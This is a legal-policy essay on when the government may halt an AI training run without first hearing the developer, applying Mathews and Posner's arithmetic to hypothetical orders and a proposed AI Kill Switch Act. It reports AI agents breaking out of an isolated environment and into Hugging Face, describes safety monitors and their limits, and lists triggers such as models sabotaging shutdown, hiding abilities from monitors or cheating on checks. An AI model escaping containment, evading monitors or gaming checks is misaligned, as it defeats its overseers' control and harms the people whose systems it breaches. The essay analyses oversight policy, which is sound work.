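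A preservation order would not stop a developer determined to break the law, but under *Hesai* an official would need evidence that this developer was likely to do so. The stage of the run also matters, because a developer that gets two days' notice on day 88, unlike one that gets it on day 50, has time to finish its model.

### Why most runs are not emergencies

The Hugging Face incident is also good evidence that most training runs do not present an emergency. The first warning came two months before the attack, and the agents obtained only limited private data, along with credentials to some of the company's systems. The agents also lacked the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. OpenAI later found that, in the same kind of test, ChatGPT's normal setup could reduce how often a model tried to compromise computer systems by more than 100-fold.

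Anthropic's assessment of its own models supports the same conclusion. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from a model acting against its developers' intentions from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents. According to The Next Web, the company thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of very low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic also kept a more powerful internal model from release but did not slow its development broadly.

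Anthropic has an interest in rating its own risks low, and its rating covers catastrophes, not break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. Still, a government that claimed every large training run was an emergency would have to explain why neither company's evidence supports that claim.

This evidence may not stay good for long. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three outside investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon, and their developers may not have security staff like OpenAI's.

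Courts can take into account changes in how urgently the government needs to act. Kennedy explained in *Good* that the government once had to seize property for unpaid taxes quickly because it depended on the money. In 1902, nearly 75 percent of federal revenue came from liquor, customs and tobacco taxes. By 1931, that urgency was gone, and taxpayers normally had a hearing first. With AI training, the urgency may increase over time, so a court should judge each halt by the evidence available at the time.

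### Milder measures

The requirement in *Good* to consider milder measures is especially important for training runs because many measures can reduce the danger without stopping everything. OpenAI used several after the July attack. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company first paused its most capable models in research clusters where they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It then restored a more limited way to run code and reviewed the remaining work case by case.

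It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August, its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold while smaller ones continued. The company acted voluntarily and knew its own systems, but its response shows that a developer can separate dangerous work from the rest.

The table applies such measures to the example run. The costs assume that any freed chips stand idle.

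| Measure | Highest daily cost | Harm it can prevent | Harm it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock and preserve the checkpoints | Close to zero | Hidden copies and lost evidence | Agents already active elsewhere |
| Cut outside connections | The cost of the chips whose work needs those connections | New break-ins | A route that nobody has found |
| Run at half speed | $2.4 million | Rapid gains in ability | Agents that are already misbehaving |
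| Continue under close monitoring | About $1 million | Misbehavior that the monitors recognize | New kinds of misbehavior |
| Full halt | $4.8 million | Further training, and the agents' work if the order covers it | Theft or misuse of an existing checkpoint |

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. At that rate, monitoring the whole run would cost $960,000 a day, or $57.6 million over 60 days, compared with $288 million for Order B. The actual cost would probably be lower, because only the work in which the model takes actions needs this kind of monitoring.

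Monitoring, unlike a halt, works only if it recognizes the dangerous behavior. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but for its review of the attack, the company had improved them to recognize the same kinds of behavior. They might do worse against a new kind of attack.

Cutting connections also requires knowing which ones to cut. The agents in July were already supposed to be offline, and they regained internet access on the same day OpenAI finished rebuilding the system they had exploited. Under Order A, nobody knows how the agents got out, so the developer's promise to isolate them would not yet be very reliable. A short halt until engineers find out how they escaped meets the requirement in *Good*.

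Order B is different because the agents have not escaped. Locking the checkpoints, cutting outside connections and monitoring the run would reduce most of the danger during a two-day reply period. Running at half speed would add little protection, since it would prevent only one day's worth of training. To justify not waiting, officials would have to identify a harm that could get past all of these measures within 48 hours, and a disputed test score alone is not enough to establish one.

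OpenAI's own alarm rule suggests how short a hearing could be in a real emergency. When its monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Fortune says Anthropic has built a similar tool and describes OpenAI's pause as automatic, but according to OpenAI, staff make the decision and automatic shutdown is a later goal.

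A government could adopt the same rule by calling the developer and giving it half an hour to explain. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's staff already have the logs, while a developer would first have to understand the government's evidence. Even so, an official would have difficulty arguing that there was no time to call when the industry allows 30 minutes for its most serious alarms.

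### What a mistaken stop costs the public

A mistaken halt harms people besides the developer. The most common objection to halts is that the United States would lose ground to foreign rivals, above all China. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could hurt American competitiveness.

This argument is stronger against Order B than against Order A. A mistaken seven-day halt would set one company back a week while its American competitors continued. A mistaken 60-day halt could matter if that company was well ahead of everyone else, though a reviewer who corrected the mistake after a few days would prevent much of the harm.

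AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to steal or to distill, which means training a new model on another model's answers. An industry-wide pause would therefore do less harm to the American lead over China. The argument applies less clearly to a halt of one company, because Chinese companies could still learn from other American models.

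Halting one developer can also favor less careful ones. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A mistaken halt would force a company to accept a competitive disadvantage it had declined to accept voluntarily, with no gain in safety.

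After the July attack, OpenAI gave priority to moving its safety and alignment work to the new secure systems. An order that shut down every chip would also stop that work, including tests that might show how the agents escaped or whether the disputed score was right. Officials could exempt those tests from the order.

Finally, companies may share less if they expect a sudden halt in response. OpenAI invited the outside investigators and gave them more than a thousand unredacted records. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they were conscious of the risk of discouraging other developers from doing the same. OpenAI also voluntarily told the administration that it would delay the release of its Astra model, according to a White House official quoted by Axios. Nobody can measure how much a mistaken halt would reduce such disclosures, but the government depends on them because it often has no other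 way to learn what happens inside a company.

### How far courts trust predictions of danger

The government will usually ask judges to defer to its predictions about security, and it will cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, a group of Americans wanted to teach peaceful dispute resolution to the Kurdistan Workers' Party and the Tamil Tigers, which the government had designated as terrorist organizations. Federal law made it a crime to give such organizations training or expert advice. The challengers argued that banning their teaching violated their freedom of speech, but the Supreme Court upheld the ban, six to three.

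Chief Justice John Roberts accepted the government's view that even peaceful help could free up resources for violence and make a terrorist group seem legitimate. He wrote that officials trying to prevent imminent harm to national security need not "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle" before courts give weight to their conclusions. Justice Stephen Breyer objected in dissent that the government had not shown specifically how this teaching would help terrorism.

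Judicial deference to official predictions helps a government that halts a training run, because nobody can prove what a half-trained model will do. A judge who knows little about AI is likely to accept an expert agency's view that a certain hacking ability would be dangerous. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling against Anthropic suggests that courts will also give officials considerable room to predict how AI systems will change.

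But *Holder* did not concern notice. Congress and the executive branch had concluded well before the case that support for terrorist groups was dangerous, and had applied that conclusion to everyone. Roberts also said that national security does not excuse judges from doing their job. In a halt case, a judge can accept the government's prediction about the model and still ask it to show the particularized need that the court required in *Hesai*.

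Courts have less reason to defer to officials on whether the halt could wait, because the answer depends on dates and events that a judge can check. If officials received the test result on day 40 and served the order on day 50, they had ten days to call the developer. If agents broke out on the morning of the order and were still active, the government has a good reason not to wait. Under *Good*, officials would also have to explain why cutting the agents' connections would not have been enough.

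Courts have another reason for caution when the government stands to gain from the order. Kennedy pointed out that the Justice Department depended on seized property to meet its budget, and that in 1990 the attorney general had urged prosecutors to seize more to reach a target of $470 million. An agency that halts a training run does not keep the model, but the government may be a customer of the developer or in a dispute with the developer.

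AI Futures Project, which supports strong controls on AI, warns that a hostile government could punish a company more easily with rules based on subjective judgments of risk than with limits on computing power that bind every company equally. A halt based on a disputed evaluation involves that kind of judgment, so a judge could reasonably ask whether other developers' models had produced the same score and, if so, why officials had not stopped them too.

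## Working out the balance for three halt orders

Powell assigned no weights to his three factors. Three years earlier, Richard Posner, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, had published a method for comparing such factors in *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration* (1973). He applied it to the Mathews test after becoming a federal appeals judge. With rough numbers, a lawyer can use the same method to work out which halt orders can wait for the developer's reply.

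### Posner's arithmetic

Posner thought legal procedure should minimize the sum of error costs and direct costs. Error costs are the losses that follow when a court or agency gets a case wrong, and direct costs are the time and money everyone spends on the case. Another dollar of procedure is worth spending only if it reduces error costs by more than a dollar. He estimated error costs by multiplying the probability of a mistake by the harm it would do.

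In one of Posner's examples, an agency wants to revoke a license and the holder demands a trial-type hearing. Posner would ask how much more often the agency would err without the hearing and how much each error would cost, then compare the result with the cost of the hearing. He expected only "crude approximations" but preferred them to deciding by instinct. He also noticed that people spend more on a case when more is at stake, which makes mistakes less likely, but only if they get a chance to present their side. A developer facing a $288 million loss would put its best engineers on a reply, but they can correct officials' mistakes only if officials ask for one.

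As a judge, Posner first applied the method in *Sutton v. City of Milwaukee* (1982), which concerned the city's practice of towing illegally parked cars without warning their owners. He multiplied what an owner stood to lose by the chance that the police were wrong. Both were small, because the owner lost the car for a few hours and police officers rarely misjudge whether a car is illegally parked. The burden of requiring notice was large, because nobody could find the driver in time and the city would have had to give up towing.

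*Sutton* helps a government that halts a training run, because Posner counted what the city would lose by waiting as well as the expense of a hearing. But he also noted that the city could easily give notice before towing an abandoned car, and a chip cluster is more like an abandoned car in that nobody is about to move it.

In *Van Harken v. City of Chicago* (1997), Posner put numbers on both sides of the balance. Chicago had replaced criminal proceedings for parking tickets with short hearings that the ticketing officer did not have to attend. Drivers claimed a right to cross-examine the officer. Posner supposed that 5 percent of drivers who contested a ticket lost by mistake and that the officer's presence would halve that rate. The average fine was $55, so the safeguard would save a driver 0.025 × $55 = $1.38 on average.

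Posner estimated that police attendance at the hearings would take 134,000 hours a year, the work of 67 full-time officers. He assumed that the number of hearings would double from 67,000, because drivers would gamble on the officer's absence, and that officers would attend half of them for two hours each. He called his calculations "inexact, to say the least", but thought they confirmed what was fairly obvious without them, and the drivers lost the case.

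Posner's guess of 5 percent may have been too low. *The Cost of Erroneous Parking Tickets*, a study by IRRPP, a research institute at the University of Illinois Chicago, examined nearly 3.6 million tickets from 2012 to 2018, concentrating on seven kinds of violation. It found that the city had issued 13.2 percent of them when the parking restriction did not apply. That is an error rate for tickets, whereas Posner was guessing at the errors that remain after a hearing. His rough guess was still good enough, because even if 13.2 percent were the right rate for hearings, the officer's presence would save a driver only $3.63, far too little to justify two hours of police time.

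Other judges have been less fond of formulas than Posner. In a 1986 case, *American Hospital Supply*, he proposed one for preliminary injunctions, which are orders that stop an activity until a trial. A judge would grant the injunction if the harm from refusing it, times the chance that the plaintiff was right, exceeded the harm from granting it, times the chance that the plaintiff was wrong. Linda Mullenix, a law professor and critic of the formula, titled her account of how it fared "The Short Happy Life of Formula Posner". A lawyer who brings numbers to a halt case should therefore expect the judge to use them as a check on the argument, the purpose Posner described in *Sutton*.

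### A formula for halts

Suppose an official can stop a training run now or first give the developer a few days to reply. The table defines the relevant quantities and gives their values for Order B, the 60-day pause based on a disputed test result.

| Symbol | Meaning | Order B |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Chance that the stop is mistaken | 0.7 |
| *r* | Share of mistaken stops that a reply would prevent | 0.5 |
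| *V* | Developer's loss from a mistaken stop | $288 million |
| *p* | Chance that the danger is real | 0.3 |
| *h* | Chance, on any one day, that a real danger causes the harm | 0.1% |
| *T* | Days of delay | 2 |
| *L* | Size of the harm | Unknown |

*V* is the chip time lost if the chips stand idle for all 60 days. *p* and *q* come from the earlier example of a screening test, where about 30 percent of stops were justified. *r* is one half, the share that replies were assumed to clear. Nobody has measured *h*, so 0.1 percent is only a starting point.

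A reply helps the developer if the stop would have been a mistake and the reply would have prevented it. The chance of both is *q* × *r*, and each mistake prevented saves *V*, so the expected saving is *q* × *r* × *V*. Waiting hurts the public if the danger is real and causes harm during the delay. With a small daily chance *h*, the chance of harm over the whole delay is about *h* × *T*, so the expected harm is *p* × *h* × *T* × *L*. Officials should hear the developer first when

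*q* × *r* × *V* > *p* × *h* × *T* × *L*.

Posner never wrote this formula, but it follows his method. It leaves out the direct cost of the reply, which is tiny by comparison. It also measures everything, including deaths, in dollars, which matters most when the possible harm is very large.

### Order B: a disputed test result

For Order B, the expected saving from a reply is

0.7 × 0.5 × $288 million = $100.8 million,

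or about $101 million. The expected harm from waiting two days is

0.3 × 0.001 × 2 × *L* = 0.0006 × *L*.

The two are equal when *L* is $168 billion. That is more than the damage from Hurricane Katrina in 2005, which was about $125 billion. An official who skips the reply therefore has to defend the view that this model, if dangerous, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster on that scale on each of days 51 and 52. A test score alone would not support that, because it measures an ability but not whether anyone, or the model itself, could use it that week.

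The break-even figure moves a good deal when the inputs change.

| Change to Order B | Expected saving | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | $101 million | $168 billion |
| Replies prevent one mistaken stop in five | $40 million | $67 billion |
| Idle chips recover three-quarters of their value | $25 million | $42 billion |
| A second, independent test agrees (*q* = 0.23, *p* = 0.77) | $33 million | $22 billion |
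| A later hearing ends a mistaken pause in 7 days | $12 million | $20 billion |
| The daily chance of harm is 1% | $101 million | $17 billion |

Of the factors in the balance, the government has the most control over how soon it reviews the order. If a later hearing reliably ended a mistaken pause within seven days, the developer would lose at most $33.6 million instead of $288 million. The expected saving from letting the developer reply before the halt would fall to 0.7 × 0.5 × $33.6 million = $11.8 million, and the break-even harm would fall to about $20 billion.

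A prompt hearing after the halt therefore weakens the developer's claim to one beforehand, as it did for the drivers in *Mackey v. Montrym*. This holds only if the review happens within seven days. If the agency promises a week but takes two months, the developer still loses the $288 million, so a judge should estimate the delay from the agency's record of completing reviews rather than from its promise.

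The government can also strengthen its case by having an outside laboratory run a second test. If the laboratory needs a week to confirm the result, officials have a week to hear the developer.

### Order A: an admitted breakout

Under Order A, the developer admits that its agents broke out, and the seven-day halt would cost at most $33.6 million. If the chance of a mistaken stop is one in ten and a reply would prevent half of the mistakes, the expected saving is 0.1 × 0.5 × $33.6 million, or about $1.7 million.

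For the harm, suppose the agents could do $10 billion in damage, which is roughly the White House's estimate for NotPetya, a 2017 Russian cyberattack that spread through company networks around the world. With a 90 percent chance that the danger is real and a 1 percent chance each day that it causes the harm, waiting two days costs

0.9 × 0.01 × 2 × $10 billion = $180 million.

The expected harm is more than a hundred times the expected saving, so officials should stop the run first. That would hold even if their estimate of *L* were far too high, because the break-even harm is only about $93 million.

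At these values, waiting puts $90 million at risk per day, so the amount at risk reaches the $1.7 million in 27 minutes. A reply prepared that quickly would also prevent fewer mistakes than one prepared over two days. Officials can avoid the delay by giving the order and asking for the engineers' account in the same call, then narrowing the order while it is in force.

The answer depends more on whether the agents are still a threat than on the developer's admission. If engineers had already found and closed the route, and the daily chance of harm had fallen to 1 in 20,000, waiting two days would cost an expected $900,000. That is less than the reply would save, so officials should wait. As in *Good*, an admission does not by itself show that the government cannot wait.

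### Order C: pause now, delete later

Order C combines an indefinite pause with an instruction to delete the checkpoints, and the two parts need separate calculations. If officials lock the checkpoints and stop the run, the developer cannot use or improve the model, and most of the danger from waiting disappears. Some danger remains because someone might still steal the checkpoints. Suppose a dangerous checkpoint has a 1 in 100,000 chance each day of being stolen and causing harm.

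Deleting the checkpoints by mistake would destroy work worth $240 million. With the same *q* and *r* as in Order B, a reply before deletion saves an expected $84 million. The expected harm from waiting two days is 0.3 × 0.00001 × 2 × *L*, so the two are equal when *L* is $14 trillion.

That allows for much more process than a two-day reply. Suppose a 30-day hearing with expert witnesses would prevent 80 percent of mistaken deletions. The expected saving rises to $134 million, and the break-even harm is still about $1.5 trillion. A later hearing can reduce *V* for a pause but not for a deletion, because a court cannot restore what was deleted.

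Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, gave two reasons to treat an irreversible loss as special: it may remove choices that people would want later, or it may destroy something unique. Deleting a checkpoint clearly removes choices, including the government's, because engineers could no longer examine the model to learn where the dangerous ability came from or whether the test was faulty. The second reason is weaker here, since the developer could train a similar model, though probably not an identical one.

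The pause in Order C rests on the same evidence as Order B, so the same break-even figure applies. Officials could impose the pause before a hearing if the hearing took place within seven days and they could support a possible harm above about $20 billion. An official who wants a model destroyed presumably believes it could do more damage than that. If officials cannot support the figure, the developer should have two days to reply before the pause as well.

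### Dangerous runs that a reply would clear

So far, the formula includes only the mistakes that a reply prevents. But a persuasive reply can also lead officials to let a dangerous run continue. Posner counted errors in both directions in 1973, and noted that courts could be certain of never convicting an innocent person only if they convicted nobody. Wolfram's *Parameterizing Mathews versus Eldridge*, an interactive model of the test, likewise has separate settings for the harm of wrongly acting against someone and the harm of wrongly leaving them alone.

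Let *w* be the share of dangerous runs that a reply wrongly clears, and *D* the number of days that a cleared run continues. Each wrongly cleared run adds *D* days of exposure to the danger, so the condition becomes

*q* × *r* × *V* > *p* × *h* × *L* × (*T* + *w* × *D*).

If officials wrongly cleared one dangerous run in ten because of the reply, *w* would be 0.1. Under Order B, a two-day reply would leave 38 days of training, so the public would in effect bear 2 + 0.1 × 38 = 5.8 days of risk. The break-even harm would fall from $168 billion to about $58 billion. Wrong clearances account for nearly two-thirds of the risk, which suggests that officials should worry more about believing a bad argument than about the two-day wait.

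This calculation weighs slightly too heavily against the reply, because a later hearing can also clear a dangerous run. Only the additional risk of error from the reply should count. If the later hearing would wrongly clear one dangerous run in twenty, *w* drops to 0.05 and the break-even harm rises to about $86 billion. Hearing officers might do better than that with more time, or worse if the developer's lawyers are much better than the government's.

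Officials can also reduce *D* by letting a run continue for seven days under close monitoring and then reviewing new evidence, instead of clearing it for good. If the second review caught the danger, a wrongly cleared run would add seven days of risk instead of 38, and the break-even harm would be about $124 billion. The formula leaves out what a finished model might do after day 90, which could be worse than anything it does in training, so it understates the value of a second review before the model is finished.

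### When the possible harm is enormous

The break-even figures give a definite answer only if someone can estimate how large *L* might be. Some supporters of halts fear human extinction, a harm so large that it would determine the result almost regardless of the evidence.

The same problem arose when people sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Case of the Collider and the Great Black Hole* (2010), those suits failed for lack of jurisdiction, so no judge had to weigh the danger. Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) examines what would have happened if a judge had weighed it.

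Posner had already tried the calculation for an American accelerator. He valued the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion, or $500 trillion after discounting, and put the chance at one in ten million a year for ten years, for an expected loss of $500 million. The project's expected benefits exceeded its other costs by only $400 million, so he concluded that it might not be worth running. Johnson raised the annual benefit of research from $250 million to $350 million and lowered the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000. These inputs were as defensible as Posner's, and they turned the $100 million loss into a $1.1 billion gain.

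Halts have the same weakness. The next table uses the simple formula to estimate the expected harm from a two-day wait under Order B for three sizes of disaster. Officials should compare each figure with the $101 million that a reply would save.

| Daily chance of harm | *L* = $10 billion | *L* = $1 trillion | *L* = $600 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $6 million | $600 million | $360 billion |
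| 1 in 100,000 | $60,000 | $6 million | $3.6 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | $600 | $60,000 | $36 million |

If a dangerous model could cause extinction, officials could skip the developer's reply whenever the daily chance was above about one in 3.6 million. No evaluation can distinguish that from one in 36 million, at which they would have to allow the reply. Valuing extinction at $600 trillion is also low. Johnson valued six billion lives at $5 million each, the usual figure from studies of what workers demand for dangerous jobs, and got $30 quadrillion. When he counted future generations until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, the total was $3.87 septillion ($3.87 × 10²⁴). With that value, officials could skip the letter to the developer at any chance that anyone could estimate.

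An argument this strong also justifies too much, because it would let officials halt a company without a hearing even when the company was obeying the rule. A company at the limit that AI Futures Project suggests, a 1 percent chance of existential disaster per month, would impose an expected loss of about $400 billion every two days. The same reasoning defeats the split of Order C, since with a harm of $600 trillion, a two-day delay in deleting a locked checkpoint would cost an expected $3.6 billion and save $84 million.

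A developer could make the same kind of argument. If its model had a one-in-a-million chance of helping to prevent some other $600 trillion disaster, stopping it permanently would cost the public an expected $600 million. Neither side has any evidence for its number, so the balance would favor whichever side guessed higher.

### Four ways to limit the effect

A legislature could cap the harm that officials may count. With a cap of $100 billion, waiting two days under Order B would cost at most $60 million, less than the $101 million that a reply would save, so officials would have to hear the developer before halting training. If a later hearing would end a mistaken pause within seven days, they could halt training first. A cap makes the calculation predictable, but the result depends largely on the cap's size, and raising it to $200 billion would reverse the result for Order B. A cap also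 treats a disaster that ruins one city the same as one that kills everybody.

Posner's low value for a life worked partly like a cap. He reduced it from about $5 million to $50,000 because people seem to demand very little for bearing tiny risks. Johnson objected that a death is the same loss whether the accident that caused it was likely or unlikely. That seems right, but a legislature might still cap the value of the loss because officials can too easily exaggerate it.

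An evidence threshold restricts when officials may use *L* without changing *L* itself. They could count a harm only if they had evidence, specific to this run, of how it could happen during the days of delay. For Order B, that might be evidence of a working connection to outside computers, an employee with a plan, or a thief already inside the network. This threshold would fit the D.C. Circuit's requirement of a particularized need in *Hesai*.

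The threshold works badly for new kinds of danger. Officials may have no evidence of how the first disaster of its kind would unfold, and the best evidence is usually on the developer's computers. A danger just below the threshold would get no weight, however many people it might kill. Officials could reduce these problems by accepting weaker evidence for a two-day pause than for deletion, and by giving less benefit of the doubt to a developer that refuses access to its logs.

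A judge could also examine how reliable each side's argument is, without deciding who is right about the science. Johnson suggested asking how new the underlying theory is, how long the chain of reasoning is, whether the experts have a stake in the answer, and whether the organization discourages dissent. Johnson (2017) returned to the idea in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, arguing that courts can and must evaluate uncertain research risks through qualitative reasoning.

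He drew part of the 2009 argument from three Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, who pointed out that an expert's estimate holds only if the expert's reasoning is sound. Suppose a developer calculates that its run has one chance in a billion of causing a disaster. If there is one chance in a thousand that the calculation is flawed, and a flawed calculation would leave a 1 percent chance of disaster, then the overall risk is

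0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the developer's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. A judge should therefore put little trust in a company's very small numbers. An official's figure of one in 3.6 million deserves no more trust, since it too depends on reasoning that nobody has tested.

This approach would help judges spot a weak argument, but it does not produce a value for *L* or *h*. Asking about bias may not help them choose between the parties either, because the developer's engineers, the agency's staff and the outside laboratories would all have something to gain or lose. Johnson noticed the same problem among physicists, who feared for either their livelihoods or their lives.

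In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) suggests a more practical approach for regulators who face an irreversible harm and do not know how large or likely it is. He would have them take an "option", a precaution that preserves the chance to prevent the harm later. He also thinks a possible catastrophe justifies special precautions against the worst case. Officials could immediately lock a training run's checkpoints and cut its outside connections, and if that was not enough, pause the run for two days while they read the developer's reply.

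A two-day pause would cost the developer at most $9.6 million, one-thirtieth of the cost of Order B, and would give the public most of the same protection. An enormous *L* would then be a reason to issue a reversible order quickly, but not to delete anything or postpone the hearing for months.

The cost of precautions still adds up. Two-day pauses for all 135 alarms in the earlier screening example would cost up to $1.3 billion, including $912 million for the 95 safe runs. It is also unclear how much a "special" precaution may cost. Sunstein himself warned in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle can forbid every choice, because doing nothing and taking precautions both carry risks. A pause might, for example, let a reckless competitor take the lead.

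The evidence threshold and the short pause work best together. Officials with only a general fear of catastrophe could preserve the checkpoints and ask the developer to reply within two days. Officials with evidence that this run could cause serious harm within those two days could also pause the run while they waited. Neither group could order deletion before a hearing, whatever value they gave *L*.

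## The hearing after the halt

An official who stops a training run without first hearing from the developer still owes it a hearing afterward. Courts have let officials postpone a hearing in an emergency, but not skip it. The calculation for Order B relied on that later hearing, because stopping first was much easier to justify if a reviewer could end a mistaken pause within a week.

A later hearing can be as simple as a letter to the official who issued the order or as elaborate as a trial with witnesses. A legislature that creates a halt power has to settle several points, and the table shows the extremes of each.

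| Choice | Best for the government | Best for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | None | A fixed number of days from the order |
| Decision-maker | The official who issued the order | A judge |
| Burden of proof | The developer must show that the run is safe | The government must show that it is dangerous |
| Standard of proof | Reasonable grounds | More likely than not, or higher |
| Evidence | A summary | The whole unclassified file, including results that help the developer |
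| Nobody decides in time | The order stays in force | The order lapses |
| Suspension by a court | Only after the agency has finished | From the first day |

When an agency misses its deadline, keeping the order in force burdens the developer, while letting it lapse puts the public at risk. Federal courts already let temporary restraining orders issued without notice to the other side lapse after at most 14 days, unless the judge extends them for good cause or the other side agrees to an extension.

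### How the Supreme Court has judged delay

In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a suspension that could end before a hearing resolved whether it was justified. A harness-racing horse trained by John Barchi tested positive for a drug after a June 1976 race in New York. State rules presumed that the trainer was at fault unless he could show otherwise. Barchi denied fault, and two lie-detector tests supported him. The track steward suspended his license for 15 days. Barchi could have had a hearing, but the law set no date for it, gave the racing board 30 days afterward to decide, and kept the suspension in force in the meantime.

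The Court held that the state could suspend Barchi before a hearing. The testing official's report gave probable cause, or reasonable grounds, to believe that someone had drugged the horse, and investigators had let Barchi tell his side informally. But the hearing afterward was inadequate, because it was "as likely as not" that a trainer would serve the whole suspension before the state had to prove anything. The Court saw little or no state interest in delay and required a hearing that would finish "without appreciable delay". Four justices, in an opinion by Justice Brennan, would have gone further and required a full hearing either before the suspension or immediately after it.

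The government did better in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988). A federal grand jury had indicted the president of a small Iowa bank for lying to the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, and the FDIC suspended him without a hearing. By law, the agency had to hold one within 30 days of his request and decide within another 60. The Court unanimously upheld this 90-day limit.

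Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a court judging such a delay should examine the importance of the private interest and the harm delay does to it, the government's reason for the delay, and the likelihood that the first decision was a mistake. He cited *Mathews* for this list, which is close to the Mathews test with delay in place of a missing procedure. He considered the likelihood of a mistake perhaps the most significant factor, and thought it was low because a grand jury, which is independent of the FDIC, had found probable cause. He also thought the banker had an interest in a careful decision, since an agency in a hurry would probably resolve its doubts by leaving the suspension in place.

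The two cases show that no single number of days is right. Barchi's 15-day suspension failed, although it was much shorter than Mallen's, because the hearing could easily come too late to matter and nobody outside the racing board had confirmed that he was at fault. Order B looks more like Barchi's case. It rests on a test result that no independent body has checked, and it lasts 60 days, so a decision on day 90 would come a month after the order had expired.

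The latest major decision, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), uses a different test from Mathews. Alabama police stopped Halima Culley's son in her car and found marijuana and a loaded handgun. They kept the car, and 10 days later the state sued to keep it permanently through civil forfeiture, which lets the government take property connected with a crime. Culley recovered the car after 20 months because she had not known about the drugs, though she had waited a year and a half to raise that defense. She and another owner argued that the Mathews test entitled them to a preliminary hearing, soon after the seizure, on whether the police could hold their cars until the forfeiture hearing.

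The Court held, six to three, that the Constitution requires a timely forfeiture hearing but no separate preliminary hearing. Courts decide whether a hearing is timely using four factors from *United States v. $8,850* (1983), a case about cash that customs officers had seized. The factors, which come from the right to a speedy criminal trial, are the length of the delay, the reason for it, whether the owner asked for a hearing, and whether the delay harmed the owner.

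At least four federal appeals courts had been using the Mathews test for this question, and the U.S. Supreme Court had agreed to decide which of the two tests applied. Justice Brett Kavanaugh did not apply *Mathews* because the Court had later decided *$8,850* and a 1986 case about a seized car without using its test, and he thought those two decisions settled the matter. He added that the Mathews test would probably have given the same answer. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in a concurrence that the test should not be used in such cases at all.

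*Culley* probably does not control halts. A footnote limits it to the question of a separate preliminary hearing in civil forfeiture, and Orders A and B suspend an activity without taking title to anything. The *Mallen* factors fit better. The government would still cite *Culley* against a developer that claimed a constitutional right to both a quick hearing and a full one. A statute could grant both, since Kavanaugh wrote that legislatures remain free to offer more than the constitutional minimum. A sensible developer would request its hearing on the first day, in case a judge used the *$8,850* factors.

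### The emergency clause of the AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, sets deadlines that can be compared with these cases. To trigger its emergency clause, the Secretary of Homeland Security must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency and consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

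Four kinds of event count, unless they happen during structured testing. The first is a model sabotaging or interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down. The second is a model doing something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The third is a model hiding an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown system. The fourth is a loss of control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that the developer or operator did not intend.

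The definition of a loss of control is broad. A coding model that cheats to make a customer's program pass its checks is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. The clause also doesn't require the secretary to find that the danger continues or that there was no time to call the company, so the secretary could issue an order in July over something that ended in May. *Hesai* would still require a particularized need for skipping notice, because Congress cannot waive the Constitution.

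The secretary may order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. This can include stopping inference (running a trained model to answer requests), cutting off some or all users, and shutting the system down. If the incident is over, the developer's best argument for a milder order rests on the word "immediacy."

The company must then preserve the model's weights and the records of what it did, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has obeyed. Preserving the weights rules out the deletion in Order C, at least at this stage. The secretary must send Congress a report on the determination behind the order, but the bill does not require the department to give the company its reasons or evidence.

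The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The request does not suspend the order. The secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days from the date of the order to ask the D.C. Circuit to review it, but the court has no deadline to rule. The clause does not require the company to seek reconsideration first, so it could go to court on the first day.

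A company that defies the order faces a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, which the bill does not guarantee before a shutdown. If the developer in the running example ignored an order and trained for the remaining 40 days, it could face up to $800 million in penalties for finishing a run that cost $432 million.

### Whether the bill reaches a model in training

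The listed actions mostly concern finished models, since a model in training has no users to cut off. But these are only actions that an order "may include", and shutting down a system that is still in training would stop the run. The part of the bill on the rules that the department must write mentions throttling the computing power allocated to a model, which is the clearest hint that the drafters thought about more than public access.

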